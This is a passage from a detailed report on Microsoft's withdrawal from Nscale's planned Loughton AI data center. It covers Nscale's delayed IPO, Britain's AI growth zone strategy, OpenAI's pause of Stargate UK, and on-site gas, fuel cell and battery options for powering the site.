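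The greater risk is that other projects will fail in the same way. Dina points out that a computing contract counts in full as soon as both sides sign it, which can be years before any chips are running. In August, about 25,000 of Nscale's nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips were running. The company had not disclosed how much of its contract value depended on construction milestones or available capacity, according to The Energy Mag. Microsoft's exit from Loughton gave investors an example of an announced deal that brought in no rent because the site was not ready.

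How far Loughton's example applies to Nscale's other sites is debatable. The sites abroad don't depend on London's grid, so a shortage there doesn't directly affect them. But Nscale was also six months late at its Norwegian flagship, which London's grid could not have delayed. Loughton's particular problem therefore seems unlikely to recur in Texas or Portugal, though Nscale has yet to show that it can build on time at the scale it has promised.

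The Anthropic contract is a far bigger test, worth about 15 times the estimated value of the Loughton lease. Nscale needs to raise at least $30bn to build the data centers, and Anthropic might end the contract if the funding or construction falls behind, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). That $30bn is more than twice the $14.6bn at which investors valued Nscale in March 2026. Losing the Anthropic contract would remove about 43% of the August total.

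### The postponed listing

Nscale had hoped to sell up to $3bn of shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2026, at a valuation of as much as $35bn. That was already ambitious, given that a larger rival, CoreWeave, had to cut the size and price of its listing in March 2025 and raised about $1.5bn.

Some commentators doubted Nscale's valuation before Microsoft left. Three weeks earlier, The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026) quoted FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, as saying that it looked "heroic". The valuation was more than double the one at which investors had bought in March, and the company had little operating history.

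The plan slipped in the weeks after the withdrawal:

- On 10 November the Telegraph reported that executives were considering whether to wait until 2027. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed the story but could not immediately verify it.
- On 13 November Nscale's amended prospectus still had no price range, which a company normally adds shortly before it starts selling shares.
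- On 23 November news emerged that Nscale had paused most hiring for the coming months and was cutting nonessential spending.
- By 3 December Bloomberg had reported that Nscale had postponed the listing to 2027, according to Dobler (2026), in *Nscale verschiebt seinen Börsengang auf 2027*.

Nscale was considering the first quarter of 2027, with March the most likely month, but had not fixed a date.

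Loughton was probably one of several causes of the IPO delay. A second Chinese report, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), attributes it to wavering investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction obstacles in countries including the UK and Norway. Nscale also had to correct its statement about Microsoft's option in Texas in early November, which cannot have helped. It is hard to say how the listing would have gone if Microsoft had stayed at Loughton, but Nscale would still have had a large loss, a delayed site in Norway and an unfunded contract with Anthropic.

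The hiring pause is weaker evidence of trouble than it might seem. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees to 1,100 in less than a year, and the pause mainly affected back-office staff, not data center construction, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). The same report presents the pause as preparation for the company's stock market listing, and Nscale has good reason to control its overheads before public investors see its accounts.

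Delaying the listing by a few months matters more to Nscale than it would to a profitable company, because Nscale needs the money sooner. The listing would have raised only a tenth of the $30bn required for Anthropic, but lenders usually want shareholders to put in part of the cost of a project, so new equity would have made it easier to borrow the rest. Nscale could still raise money privately, as it did in March.

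### How large Loughton was for Britain

Loughton can look either trivial or very important to Britain, depending on the comparison.

| Loughton | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 90 MW | The 6 GW of AI capacity that the government says Britain will need by 2030 | 0.8% to 1.5% |
| 50 to 90 MW | The 2.4 GW of data centers already in the UK | 2.1% to 3.8% |
| 23,040 GPUs | The 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI | 4.2 times as many |

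Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025. It uses an older Nvidia chip, the GH200, so comparing chip counts understates how much more powerful Loughton would have been. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 0.72 exaFLOPS for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. The 320 racks in Loughton's first stage would therefore have reached about 230 exaFLOPS, roughly 11 times Isambard-AI's total of about 21 on the same measure. That would have been equal to more than half of the 420 exaFLOPS that the government wants from all its public research machines by 2030.

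The two kinds of comparison differ so much because most British data centers host websites, store files and process payments rather than train or run large AI models, but their power still counts toward the 2.4 GW. A megawatt at Loughton would have supported much more AI computing than a megawatt at an average British data center. Almost any supercomputer looks unimportant as a share of national data center power. Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful computers in the country, uses only about 5 MW, or 0.2% of the total.

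Comparing Loughton with Isambard-AI, by contrast, exaggerates its size, because a university machine built on a public budget is small by the AI industry's standards. Microsoft's deal in Texas alone covers 4.5 times as many chips as Loughton. Loughton was also going to serve Microsoft's paying customers, so Microsoft's withdrawal took nothing away from the researchers who rely on Isambard-AI for computing power they could not easily afford.

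A better comparison would be with all the AI chips running in Britain in 2027, when Loughton was due to open, but the government does not appear to publish that figure. The loss would probably look substantial by that measure, but it looks much smaller against plans for 2030. Reaching 6 GW would take 120 installations the size of Loughton's first stage, so missing one would have little effect on the total.

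Microsoft could also replace the capacity. If it installs as many chips at another British site, Britain will have lost little except time. If it uses Norway or Portugal instead, British companies could still rent the chips over the internet, but the construction work and tax revenue would go abroad, and the machines would be subject to another country's laws.

Losing Loughton did much more damage to Nscale's own plans for Britain. OpenAI withdrew from Stargate UK earlier in 2026 and blamed high energy costs, according to BNN Bloomberg. Without those two projects, 4,600 GPUs remain of the up to 58,640 that Nscale announced for the country in September 2025, or about 8%. Nscale has not named a customer to replace Microsoft or OpenAI in Britain, and nearly all its large contracts are now for sites abroad.

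## The case that Britain's AI infrastructure strategy is at fault

Nscale planned to install up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, 92% of them for Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 Microsoft had left Loughton and OpenAI had shelved its own project. Critics of the government blame its strategy for both setbacks. They say ministers treated company announcements as progress, relied on American customers who could easily leave, and promoted data centers in a country where electricity is expensive and grid connections are slow.

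On this argument, ministers wanted an early success and chose badly with Loughton. They endorsed a site near London, where the grid was already short of capacity, and left it out of the growth zones meant to solve that problem. They reserved none of its computing power for public use, so the whole project depended on Microsoft. They should have found out when the electricity was coming before calling the site the country's largest "sovereign" AI data center.

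Few critics make all of these points, and most were talking about OpenAI's project or the growth zones. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes and Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, all commented when OpenAI paused its project. According to City AM, the technology trade body techUK warned while Starmer was still prime minister that Britain could lose billions of pounds of AI investment unless it moved faster on planning and energy. MPs asked written questions about Nscale in March 2026. No select committee or public auditor appears to have reported on Loughton.

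### Counting announcements

The best evidence of how ministers counted investment comes from the North East growth zone, which they said in September 2025 could attract up to £20bn. The technology department later explained, in answer to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The £20bn was therefore the cost of filling the zone with data centers, and nobody had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes the request. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who firmly opposes the zones, advised the group on its research, but the explanation of the £20bn is the department's own.

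The same article says that ten large data centers in the region already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, and that developers had no plans for more.

By January 2026 the government was reporting £28.2bn of prospective investment across its five zones, according to Dods Political Intelligence. That equals the North East's £20bn plus £8.2bn for a complex in Lanarkshire. The £8.2bn figure appears in AInauten's *What are Britain's AI growth zones*, a machine-written summary of a Guardian investigation. The match may be a coincidence, since South Wales also had large investments. If it is not, about 70% of the total was an estimate of what the North East would need.

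The job numbers had a similar origin. The department acknowledged that a developer had supplied the estimate of 5,000 jobs for the North East, and that officials had scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. The UK government was still using the Lanarkshire figure in August 2026. According to EuropeanPowell, a minister said that 1,600 of the North East jobs would be direct, 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs across ten data centers. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales.

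These practices resemble what happened at Loughton, where ministers repeated Nscale's investment, job and opening-date figures. But bad counting did not delay the electricity. Its practical harm was probably that it gave ministers little reason to look for problems, because a project counted in full as soon as a company announced it.

Critics also object that ministers consulted mostly with industry. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centers between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers and the most senior officials had only one meeting with local authorities before making their areas growth zones. A government that wants data centers naturally talks to the companies that build them, but a developer seeking an endorsement is unlikely to volunteer doubts about its own project.

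In one of those meetings, on 3 December 2024, ministers met Nscale and the investment company Brookfield, about six weeks before the government endorsed the Loughton site. EuropeanPowell reports that the department released heavily redacted minutes, so it is unclear whether anyone asked about electricity.

Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI opportunities, became chief strategy officer of Nscale's UK business in June 2025. The department published its advice on the appointment, and there is no evidence that the move affected how officials treated Loughton. Ingham notes that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, joined Nscale's board in March 2026, too late to influence either of the government's big announcements about the site.

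### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, the same day that Microsoft announced its part in Loughton. Stargate is OpenAI's worldwide data center program, which began in Texas. In the British version, Nscale was to provide the capacity and Nvidia the chips, and OpenAI was to be the customer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the company wanted to run its models on British machines for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, research, national security and regulated industries like finance. The project would use several sites, but OpenAI named only Cobalt Park near Newcastle. The project followed a non-binding memorandum of understanding that OpenAI and the government signed in July 2025.

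OpenAI said only that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and might take 31,000 over time. Nvidia and its partners planned 120,000 GPUs for Britain, which NVIDIA (2025) said would cost up to £11bn, so more than a quarter of them depended on a customer that had not committed to taking any.

At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, the first stage's 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 MW and the full project's 31,000 about 67 MW. Cobalt Park already had about 35 MW of data centers, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, so the first stage might have fitted into existing buildings if enough space was free. The full project would have needed new buildings, at Cobalt Park or elsewhere. When OpenAI paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park or started building there.

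OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which it was supposed to explore its first order. Politico reported the pause first. OpenAI then said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible (Bergen, *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*). It gave no date for resuming (The Next Web, *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK*, 2026). Nscale declined to comment.

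OpenAI seems to have used "regulation" to mean copyright. The government had planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but musicians and other artists objected, and in late March it adopted a temporary position that ruled out open access to copyrighted works. This is a strange reason to stop Stargate UK, because OpenAI had described it as a place to run its models and could have trained them in another country. Clement-Jones called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because companies face similar copyright disputes elsewhere in Europe. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely causes.

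There is good evidence that OpenAI's plans were overstretched. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was cutting back in several places. It had closed its video app Sora in March and had recently dropped a plan to expand its main Texas campus with the software company Oracle, a decision that British energy prices cannot explain. McCluggage called the British decision a calculated pause before a multibillion-pound commitment, and suggested that OpenAI might also be pressing ministers for more support. Holmes put more of the blame on the government, which he said had left everyone "in limbo" over copyright.

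OpenAI may still have chosen which projects to cut based on energy costs. Bergen reports that OpenAI's Norwegian project was under way in April, and Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power. A company cutting its spending will usually start with the sites where computing costs the most.

BNN Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI had "withdrawn" from the partnership, but OpenAI said it was still exploring the project. The difference matters little because OpenAI had not committed to buying anything. Its agreement to provide ChatGPT and other services for British public services continues. It also remains interested in British data centers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had bid for a large site at the former Redcar steelworks, though Amazon was the favorite. The bid suggests that British energy prices do not rule out every project for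 OpenAI, at least when the site is large and is due to get power.

### What British electricity costs

Bergen describes British energy costs as among the highest in Europe, and official figures support this for industrial electricity. In 2023 the average British industrial price was about 26p per kilowatt-hour including taxes, compared with roughly 18p in France and Germany and 6.5p in the United States, according to a government comparison based on International Energy Agency data. Those prices are three years old and reflect the aftermath of the 2022 energy crisis, but they show the price differences a company choosing between countries was likely to find.

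At Loughton's ratio of power to GPUs, each GPU accounts for 2.17 kW, so an extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds 2.17p, or about 3 cents, to the cost of running it for an hour.

| Compared with | Price gap per kilowatt-hour | Extra cost in Britain per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | About 8p | About $0.23 |
| United States | About 19.5p | About $0.57 |

Nscale's estimated profit at Loughton was only $0.19 per chip-hour, before accounting for Britain's higher electricity prices. Either gap would have eliminated it. To make a profit, Nscale would have had to charge Microsoft more than the estimated $2.50 or have Microsoft pay for the electricity separately, as customers do under some data center leases.

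A site of Loughton's size would probably have paid less than the industrial average, because large users can negotiate and need less of the local network. Even so, the calculation makes OpenAI's complaint credible. Electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI computing, but a neocloud's margin is so thin that the difference in electricity prices between countries can decide whether a site makes money.

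The growth zone discounts would close only part of the gap. The discount planned for the North East, £14 per megawatt-hour (1.4p per kilowatt-hour), would save Stargate UK about 4 cents per chip-hour, or 7% of the gap with the United States and 18% of the gap with France and Germany. The discounts also do not start until April 2027, a year after OpenAI paused.

Loughton's problem, though, was when the site would get its electricity, which lower prices would not have changed. British electricity was already expensive when Microsoft agreed to lease capacity there from Nscale, and neither company has mentioned price since. OpenAI's pause is therefore good evidence for the critics' general case but weak evidence about Loughton.

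### What control would Britain have had?

Loughton would have been a British-run data center with American chips and an American customer. Whether that counts as "sovereign" depends on the definition, and the government has used two of several. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* defines sovereign compute as systems that allow organizations to process sensitive data within national borders. OpenAI used the word similarly but put more emphasis on which country's law applies. *Who owns the North East's AI economy?* (Belshaw, 2026) argues that a region can host data centers without owning the opportunity they create, and associates digital sovereignty with local ownership and control.

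| Definition | Used by | Would Loughton have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public sector owns the computing power or allocates it | AI Opportunities Action Plan | No |
| Sensitive data stays in the country | Computing, OpenAI | Yes, for customers who chose to keep it there |
| The country can act independently where it matters most | UK Compute Roadmap | Doubtful |
| Local people or institutions own and control it | Belshaw | No |

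Britain would have had some control over the site. British courts and regulators would have had authority over the building, its operator and the handling of personal data inside it. The government can also block takeovers of data infrastructure companies on national security grounds. Britain has none of these powers over a data center in Texas.

But Microsoft would have controlled access to the chips. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid order demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Replacement chips would have depended on Nvidia and American export policy. Even Nscale has large foreign investors.

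Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Even Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, since no British company makes an equivalent. Whether Britain owns the machine matters more, because a private owner's interests may differ from the country's. The University of Bristol can give a medical researcher time on Isambard-AI, but ministers would have had to pay Microsoft or Nscale to give anyone time at Loughton.

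In *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the UK government said private data centers in Britain were essential for protecting sensitive data and "ensuring resilience from global shocks". This is reasonable, because in a crisis ministers have a better chance of negotiating for computing power at home than abroad, and British law would apply. But the benefit exists only if the machines are in Britain, and the government had no means of keeping Microsoft at Loughton.

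### The government's reply

Ministers do not appear to have responded publicly to Microsoft's exit. The nearest equivalent is the technology department's April statement about OpenAI. The department said the government was focusing on "the right conditions for investment" in AI and data centers, and was still working with OpenAI and other companies to increase Britain's computing capacity. It also repeated the £100bn investment total it had cited in March to counter the Guardian's story about Loughton.

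The government does not appear to have published a version of that total that separates money spent from money promised or subtracts projects companies have abandoned.

Ministers have better arguments. The first is that companies took the risk at Loughton, and taxpayers do not appear to have lost anything. If the government encourages dozens of private projects, some will fail, but a few failures are cheaper than a state program that builds the wrong thing. This is a good defense of private investment, but a weaker one of endorsing a single project by name, which tied the government's reputation to Nscale's schedule.

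A shortage of grid capacity is also delaying data centers in the United States and Europe, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), and developers in many places are planning their own gas-fired power plants as a result. British policy therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It may still have made things worse, because developers in the United States can at least expect cheap electricity once they are connected.

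The government could also point out that its growth zones were designed for this problem, and Loughton was never in one. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has kept the zones. His government does not appear to have a separate policy on power for data centers, and seems to be relying on measures it inherited: priority for zones in the connection queue, the electricity discounts and Ofgem's reforms. Dods expects Burnham's plans to devolve political power to regional authorities to affect how much the zones benefit local people. Devolution seems unlikely to speed up connections, because National Grid and NESO plan the transmission network nationally.

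### Is Loughton typical?

Whether this defense works depends on what the rest of the program has delivered. The government does not appear to publish how many megawatts are operating, under construction and only planned, so any estimate has to come from individual projects.

| Project | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Fully operating since 2025 | About 5 MW |
| Cobalt Park, North East zone | Older data centers operating; no application to expand by April 2026 | About 35 MW |
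| Rest of the North East zone | Ten data centers with planning permission since March 2025 | No confirmed figure |
| Lanarkshire zone | Planned for 2030 | At least 500 MW intended |
| Edinburgh national supercomputer | Funding of up to £750m announced | No confirmed figure |
| Teesside, outside the five zones | Companies bidding for the site | 1.4 GW expected in 2029, 3.2 GW in 2032 |
| Loughton | Planning permission, but no grid supply or known customer | 50 to 90 MW |

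Only the first two entries include computers known to be running, and they come to about 40 MW. Cobalt Park's data centers are older than the zone, so they are not a result of the program. The table is not a full inventory, and construction may have begun at some of the other sites. But even if all five zones reached the 500 MW ministers want from each, they would provide 2.5 GW, less than half of the 6 GW the government says Britain needs by 2030. Computer Weekly judged the target out of reach unless data center operators speed up.

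Planning data so far shows no sign of the rush of development that ministers had hoped for. The property data company Search Acumen used a freedom of information request to count relevant planning permissions in the zones. South Oxfordshire, which contains the first zone at Culham, granted one in 2025, down from five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The count does not reflect the size of each development, and one large campus could matter more than five small buildings. One year is also a short trial for the policy, since the government announced its main power measures only in November 2025.

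The Lanarkshire zone, where CoreWeave and the Scottish data center company DataVita plan to build, may have the same weakness as Loughton. AInauten reports that the Guardian found public statements promising renewable power on the site, while internal documents treated the electricity supply as unresolved. If that is right, ministers again promoted a project before anyone had settled how to power it. Unlike Loughton, the zone has state-backed finance, as part of over £300m of new investment.

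Public computing is further from its target, since the AI Research Resource began with only 5% of the capacity it is supposed to have by 2030. Its machines meet the strict definition of sovereign compute, and no customer can withdraw from them as Microsoft did from Loughton. But they depend on public spending, which a later government can cut.

The most useful contrast is Teesside, where National Grid plans a new substation, Dorman Point, to serve data centers. It should open by the end of 2029 with an initial capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes, according to *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* (Woollacott, 2026). For a data center, that is roughly 1.4 GW, or 16 times what Loughton wanted, and it is due before Loughton's own connection. National Grid has yet to build the substation, and large substations are often late. But the plan suggests that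 Britain can supply very large data centers this decade if developers choose sites where the transmission network has room. That supports the government's reasons for growth zones and makes its enthusiasm for Loughton harder to defend.

The North East has also seen a similar scheme fail. *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?* (Corner, 2026) compares the data center planned at Blyth with a battery gigafactory that was promised for the area but never opened, and argues that Northumberland needs industries that grow from within. Politicians were announcing large private projects that did not yet have secure funding or customers long before they had an AI strategy, so the habit is not unique to this program.

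Loughton is typical of the program in depending on an American customer and in how early ministers celebrated it. OpenAI's pause shows that being in a growth zone does not protect a project from either problem. The way Loughton failed is less typical. It was a small site near London with no zone status, whereas most of the capacity the government is counting on would be in large campuses elsewhere, with better access to power or at least a better claim to it. It is fair to blame the strategy for promoting Loughton, but Loughton's failure does not show that the larger projects will fail too, because they are still far from completion.

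## Whether Loughton can still be built

Nscale says it still intends to build at Loughton. In its October 2026 statement, quoted by Ingham, it said it was exploring other power sources for the site as well as "other expansion sites in the UK". It had made much the same commitment in July, before news of Microsoft's exit.

Nscale does not appear to have said anything more specific since October. It has announced no order for generators, no new customer and no opening date. Elsewhere, it had about 50,000 GPUs running at seven sites by November, up from 25,000 at five in late August, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a report on its updated prospectus. In about two and a half months it switched on more chips than Loughton's first stage would have held, so it can work quickly where a building and electricity are available.

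If the grid was Loughton's only serious problem, another source of electricity should revive the project. If Nscale promised the site before it was ready, the project will probably stay slow even with power. If the site matters as little to the company as its investors say, it may make sense for Nscale to spend its money elsewhere.

### Gas engines and turbines

A gas engine works much like a car engine, burning natural gas in cylinders to turn a generator. The larger models commonly used for this produce about 4.5 MW each, so twelve could supply 50 MW. A site without a grid connection also needs spares, because engines break down and need servicing. Fifteen engines, with a combined capacity of 67.5 MW, could supply the full 50 MW with three shut down.

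Engines cost about £390,000 per megawatt before installation, according to the *Data Centre Energy Demand Study Report* (2025), which the engineering consultancies Apollo and Stantec wrote for gas network companies. Fifteen engines would cost about £26m at that price, far less than the roughly $1.5bn that the first stage of Loughton would probably cost.

Gas turbines, which resemble jet engines, produce more power from less land. But Apollo and Stantec describe them as typically much more expensive, less efficient and less flexible. They are also a poor fit for 50 MW, because a site running on two large turbines would need a third as a spare. The biggest manufacturers also have years of orders to fill.

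The site would also need a gas pipeline connection, which typically takes six to 24 months (Evison, 2026, *Data centre gas connections enquiries rise*). Engines often take a year or two to arrive, and Nscale could order them while it waited for the pipeline. If it started both in early 2027, it could plausibly have power by early 2029, about when a conventional building started at the same time would be finished. That would be perhaps two or three years before the grid connection.

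This assumes that the local gas network has spare capacity. Apollo and Stantec found three locations where existing pipes could supply data centers without significant upgrades, but they stress that capacity depends heavily on the site. Cadent, which runs the gas network around Loughton, does not appear to have said whether it could supply Langston Road.

### How much gas a 50 MW site would burn

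Suppose the site draws a steady 50 MW all year and the engines turn 40% of the energy in the gas into electricity. That efficiency is reasonable for a good engine if the energy in the gas is measured as it is for British gas bills.

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438 GWh of electricity

438 GWh ÷ 0.40 = 1,095 GWh of gas

Burning a kilowatt-hour of gas releases about 0.183 kg of carbon dioxide, so:

1,095 million kWh × 0.183 kg = about 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

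The same gas would heat about 92,000 homes, based on the ratio in Evison's article. Generating each kilowatt-hour of electricity would emit about 457 grams of carbon dioxide, more than three and a half times the 2024 average of roughly 125 grams for Britain's grid.

But the electricity does not have to be expensive. The estimate below assumes that delivered gas costs 3.5p per kilowatt-hour, carbon permits cost £50 a tonne and Nscale spreads the cost of the engines over five years.

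| Cost | Pence per kWh of electricity |
|---|---|
| Gas | 8.8 |
| Carbon permits | 2.3 |
| Servicing (assumed) | 1.2 |
| Engines | 1.2 |
| Total | 13.5 |

A large data center would probably pay less for grid electricity than the 26p per kilowatt-hour that British industry averaged in 2023. The estimate for on-site gas power also leaves out installation, the pipeline, pollution controls and some taxes. On-site power could still be cheaper than the grid, mainly because it avoids most network charges. The risk is that gas prices rise, since each extra penny per kilowatt-hour of gas adds 2.5p to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If grid power cost 20p, gas engines would stop being cheaper once gas reached about 6p.

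Cost is therefore unlikely to rule out gas at Loughton. Getting permission to burn it there looks harder.

### A power station next to a town and a forest

In England, a gas-fired power station of more than 50 MW needs consent from central government, which can take two years or more, including preparation. Fifteen engines would exceed that limit, and so would the twelve needed to carry the full load, which total 54 MW. Eleven engines would total 49.5 MW, just under the limit. With three of them in reserve, the site could run a 36 MW load, enough for about 16,600 of the planned 23,040 chips.

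A smaller power station would need permission from Epping Forest District Council, which has approved a data center but, as far as is known, not a power station to run it continuously. The government is trying to speed up planning with new legislation and more specialist planners (Standing and Thomas, 2026, *Data centres and on-site energy generation*). These changes may shorten the wait for permission, but Nscale would still have to deal with the power station's pollution.

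The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that data centers often need environmental permits because of their supporting equipment, such as generators, rather than the data center itself. To produce 50 MW of electricity, the engines would burn 125 MW of gas. That is well above the 50 MW of fuel input at which a plant needs a full environmental permit, and the 20 MW at which it generally has to join the UK's carbon trading scheme.

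In a decision on another data center's backup generators, the Environment Agency (2025) listed nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, fine particles and ammonia among the main pollutants. The equipment that removes nitrogen oxides emits a smaller amount of ammonia. Gas is cleaner than the diesel-type fuel in those generators, but engines at Loughton would run all year. Data center operators told Apollo and Stantec that they typically run their backup generators for only two to five hours a year.

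At the usual emission limit for new gas engines, the site would release roughly 300 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. Catalysts could remove most of that. The rest would still matter because Epping Forest, on the other side of the town, is a legally protected habitat that already suffers from traffic pollution. Both nitrogen oxides and ammonia add nitrogen to the soil, which harms heathland and the lichens on old trees. The prevailing south-westerly wind would probably carry much of the exhaust away from the forest, but Nscale would have to show this with detailed modeling, and would also have to satisfy the neighbors about noise.

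A case in Buckinghamshire shows the risk of leaving these questions until later. Ministers approved a 90 MW data center at Iver, the same size as the full Loughton scheme, after the local council refused it. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the decision over its environmental effects, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In January 2026 the government accepted that the permission should be quashed because of a "serious logical error". Officials had assumed that the developer could secure low-carbon energy later, according to City AM's *Court ruling tests Britain’s £1bn data centre power plans*. The case does not undo Loughton's permission, but it gives opponents a model for challenging a new application there.

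National climate policy could be an even bigger obstacle. In January 2026 Michael Shanks, as energy minister, told MPs that the government was open to data centers building their own power supplies but did not want to see unabated gas (gas without carbon capture) after 2030 (Vickers, 2026, *Why Gas-Powered Data Centres Could Soon Be Coming To Britain*). Engines that started at Loughton in 2029 would have to run beyond 2030 to power the site until its grid connection. Shanks did not announce a ban, but lenders would want to know whether one might follow.

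Cadent suggests that data centers could offset the carbon by buying biomethane, a gas made from organic waste. That could reduce the site's reported carbon emissions but would not improve local air quality, because the engines would still burn the same piped gas.

### Fuel cells

In July, Nscale appeared to prefer solid oxide fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a Californian manufacturer, according to Data Centre Review. These cells make electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air passes through a hot ceramic layer as charged particles and reacts with the fuel on the other side, which drives a current around a circuit. Because there is no flame, the process produces very little nitrogen oxide or soot.

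Fuel cells running on gas still produce carbon dioxide. They might convert 50% of the gas's energy into electricity, so a steady 50 MW would need 876 GWh of gas a year and release about 160,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is a fifth less than engines would release, but far more than the same amount of electricity from the grid would.

Bloom's standard units produce about 325 kW, so Nscale would need around 150 of them, plus spares. They can arrive quickly; in 2025 Bloom promised to power a whole data center for the software company Oracle within 90 days. But demand has grown since then, and Nscale would still have to wait for a gas connection.

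Apollo and Stantec considered leasing fuel cells, with the customer paying per kilowatt-hour instead of buying the equipment. This would suit Nscale, which needs to conserve cash and might want the fuel cells for only a few years. The consultants found that engines cost less overall but that fuel cells could become cheaper if gas prices rose. Under the assumptions in the table above, the fuel cells' better efficiency would save about 2.2p per kilowatt-hour in gas and carbon costs. Fuel cells would therefore be cheaper only if the lease cost less than about 4.6p per kilowatt-hour, which is that saving plus the 2.4p allowed for buying and servicing engines.

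Fuel cells also take up more land than engines for the same power. That could be a problem on Langston Road, where Nscale has already enlarged the planned building.

Even so, they look like the best way to power the whole first stage before the grid connection arrives. They would avoid most of the local air pollution, which is probably the strongest objection to engines so close to homes and the forest. The 50 MW planning limit and the uncertainty about gas after 2030 would remain.

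### Batteries and a smaller or flexible grid supply

Batteries cannot replace the missing grid connection because they only store electricity. Supplying 50 MW for one day would take 1,200 MWh of storage, and the batteries would then need another power source to recharge them. At an off-grid site, they would mainly smooth the sudden changes in demand that occur when thousands of chips start or stop work together.

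Batteries would be more useful with a flexible connection, which lets the network company cut the supply at busy times. If UK Power Networks cut it for four hours on winter evenings, 200 MWh of batteries could cover the gap. They would cost about £30m, assuming £150 per kilowatt-hour of storage. The network would also need enough spare capacity overnight to recharge them while the data center was running.

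Nscale could use generators during longer cuts. Suppose the network cut the supply for 5% of the year, or 438 hours. Leaving the chips idle would lose about $25m in rent at the estimated $2.50 per chip per hour, about two-thirds of Nscale's likely annual margin on the site. Running gas engines instead would use only about £2m of gas and release about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 200,000 if they ran all year. Most data centers need backup generators anyway, although Nscale would need a permit to use them this often.

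A flexible connection would therefore be much better than running on gas all year, but UK Power Networks may not be able to offer one. If the lines into the area are full only at peak times, they have spare capacity for most of the year. But a flexible contract will not help if the network needs new equipment before it can serve the site at all.

Nscale could also start with whatever firm power supply is available. At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, 10 MW would support about 4,600 GB300s and 20 MW about 9,200. Either would be a respectable AI data center. The smaller number matches the 4,600 GPUs that Nscale planned for its British cloud service with Nvidia, though it has not said that they would go to Loughton. Prefabricated modules would suit a small first stage, and Nscale already planned to use some at Loughton.

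A small stage would cost more per megawatt, because the land, the planning work and some of the electrical equipment cost much the same for 10 MW as for 50 MW. But a customer that needs less capacity than Microsoft might accept one, and it would let Nscale open the site without building a power station.

BCLP describes another route, in which a data center connects to an energy park whose owner supplies the power privately. Nobody appears to have proposed an energy park close enough to serve Loughton.

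### How far other British data centers have got with gas

Many British data center developers have asked about gas connections, but few have secured one. Evison reports that gas networks received 113 enquiries from data center developers in 2024 and 2025. The networks were processing 46 applications, and seven projects had secured connections. There are fewer projects than enquiries because some enquiries are speculative and several can relate to the same connection, according to New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025*.

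The seven secured connections are better evidence. Together they cover 15.4 TWh of gas a year. The average, 2.2 TWh, is about twice what Loughton's first stage would burn. A developer that wanted gas only for emergencies would need far less, so at least some of these projects probably intend to use gas as their main source of power, and the network could accommodate them.

Cadent has signed nine agreements with data centers and expected gas to start flowing to some of them in 2026. It has not identified the sites, so readers cannot check whether any has opened. Vickers reports that Global Energy Monitor, an American research group, knew of no British data center using a gas-fired power plant as its main source of power. Bloom has installed fuel cells at a data center in Manchester, according to Data Centre Review, which does not say how large the installation is or whether the site depends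 on it.

Loughton could therefore be one of the first British data centers to run mainly on gas. Operators told Apollo and Stantec that they were wary of being first because of the technical unknowns and the regulations. Ireland already has gas-powered data centers, so the technology is less of a risk than getting permission to use it in Britain.

Developers usually present gas as temporary, but Eastern Eye reports concerns that some sites could rely on it permanently. That could happen at Loughton if its grid connection were delayed again.

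### Finding another customer

It is unclear whether another company will replace Microsoft at Loughton, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is no longer involved in a planned UK AI data center*. The article cites a Guardian report that Microsoft left because of the power problem. If so, the site's other features may still appeal to customers.

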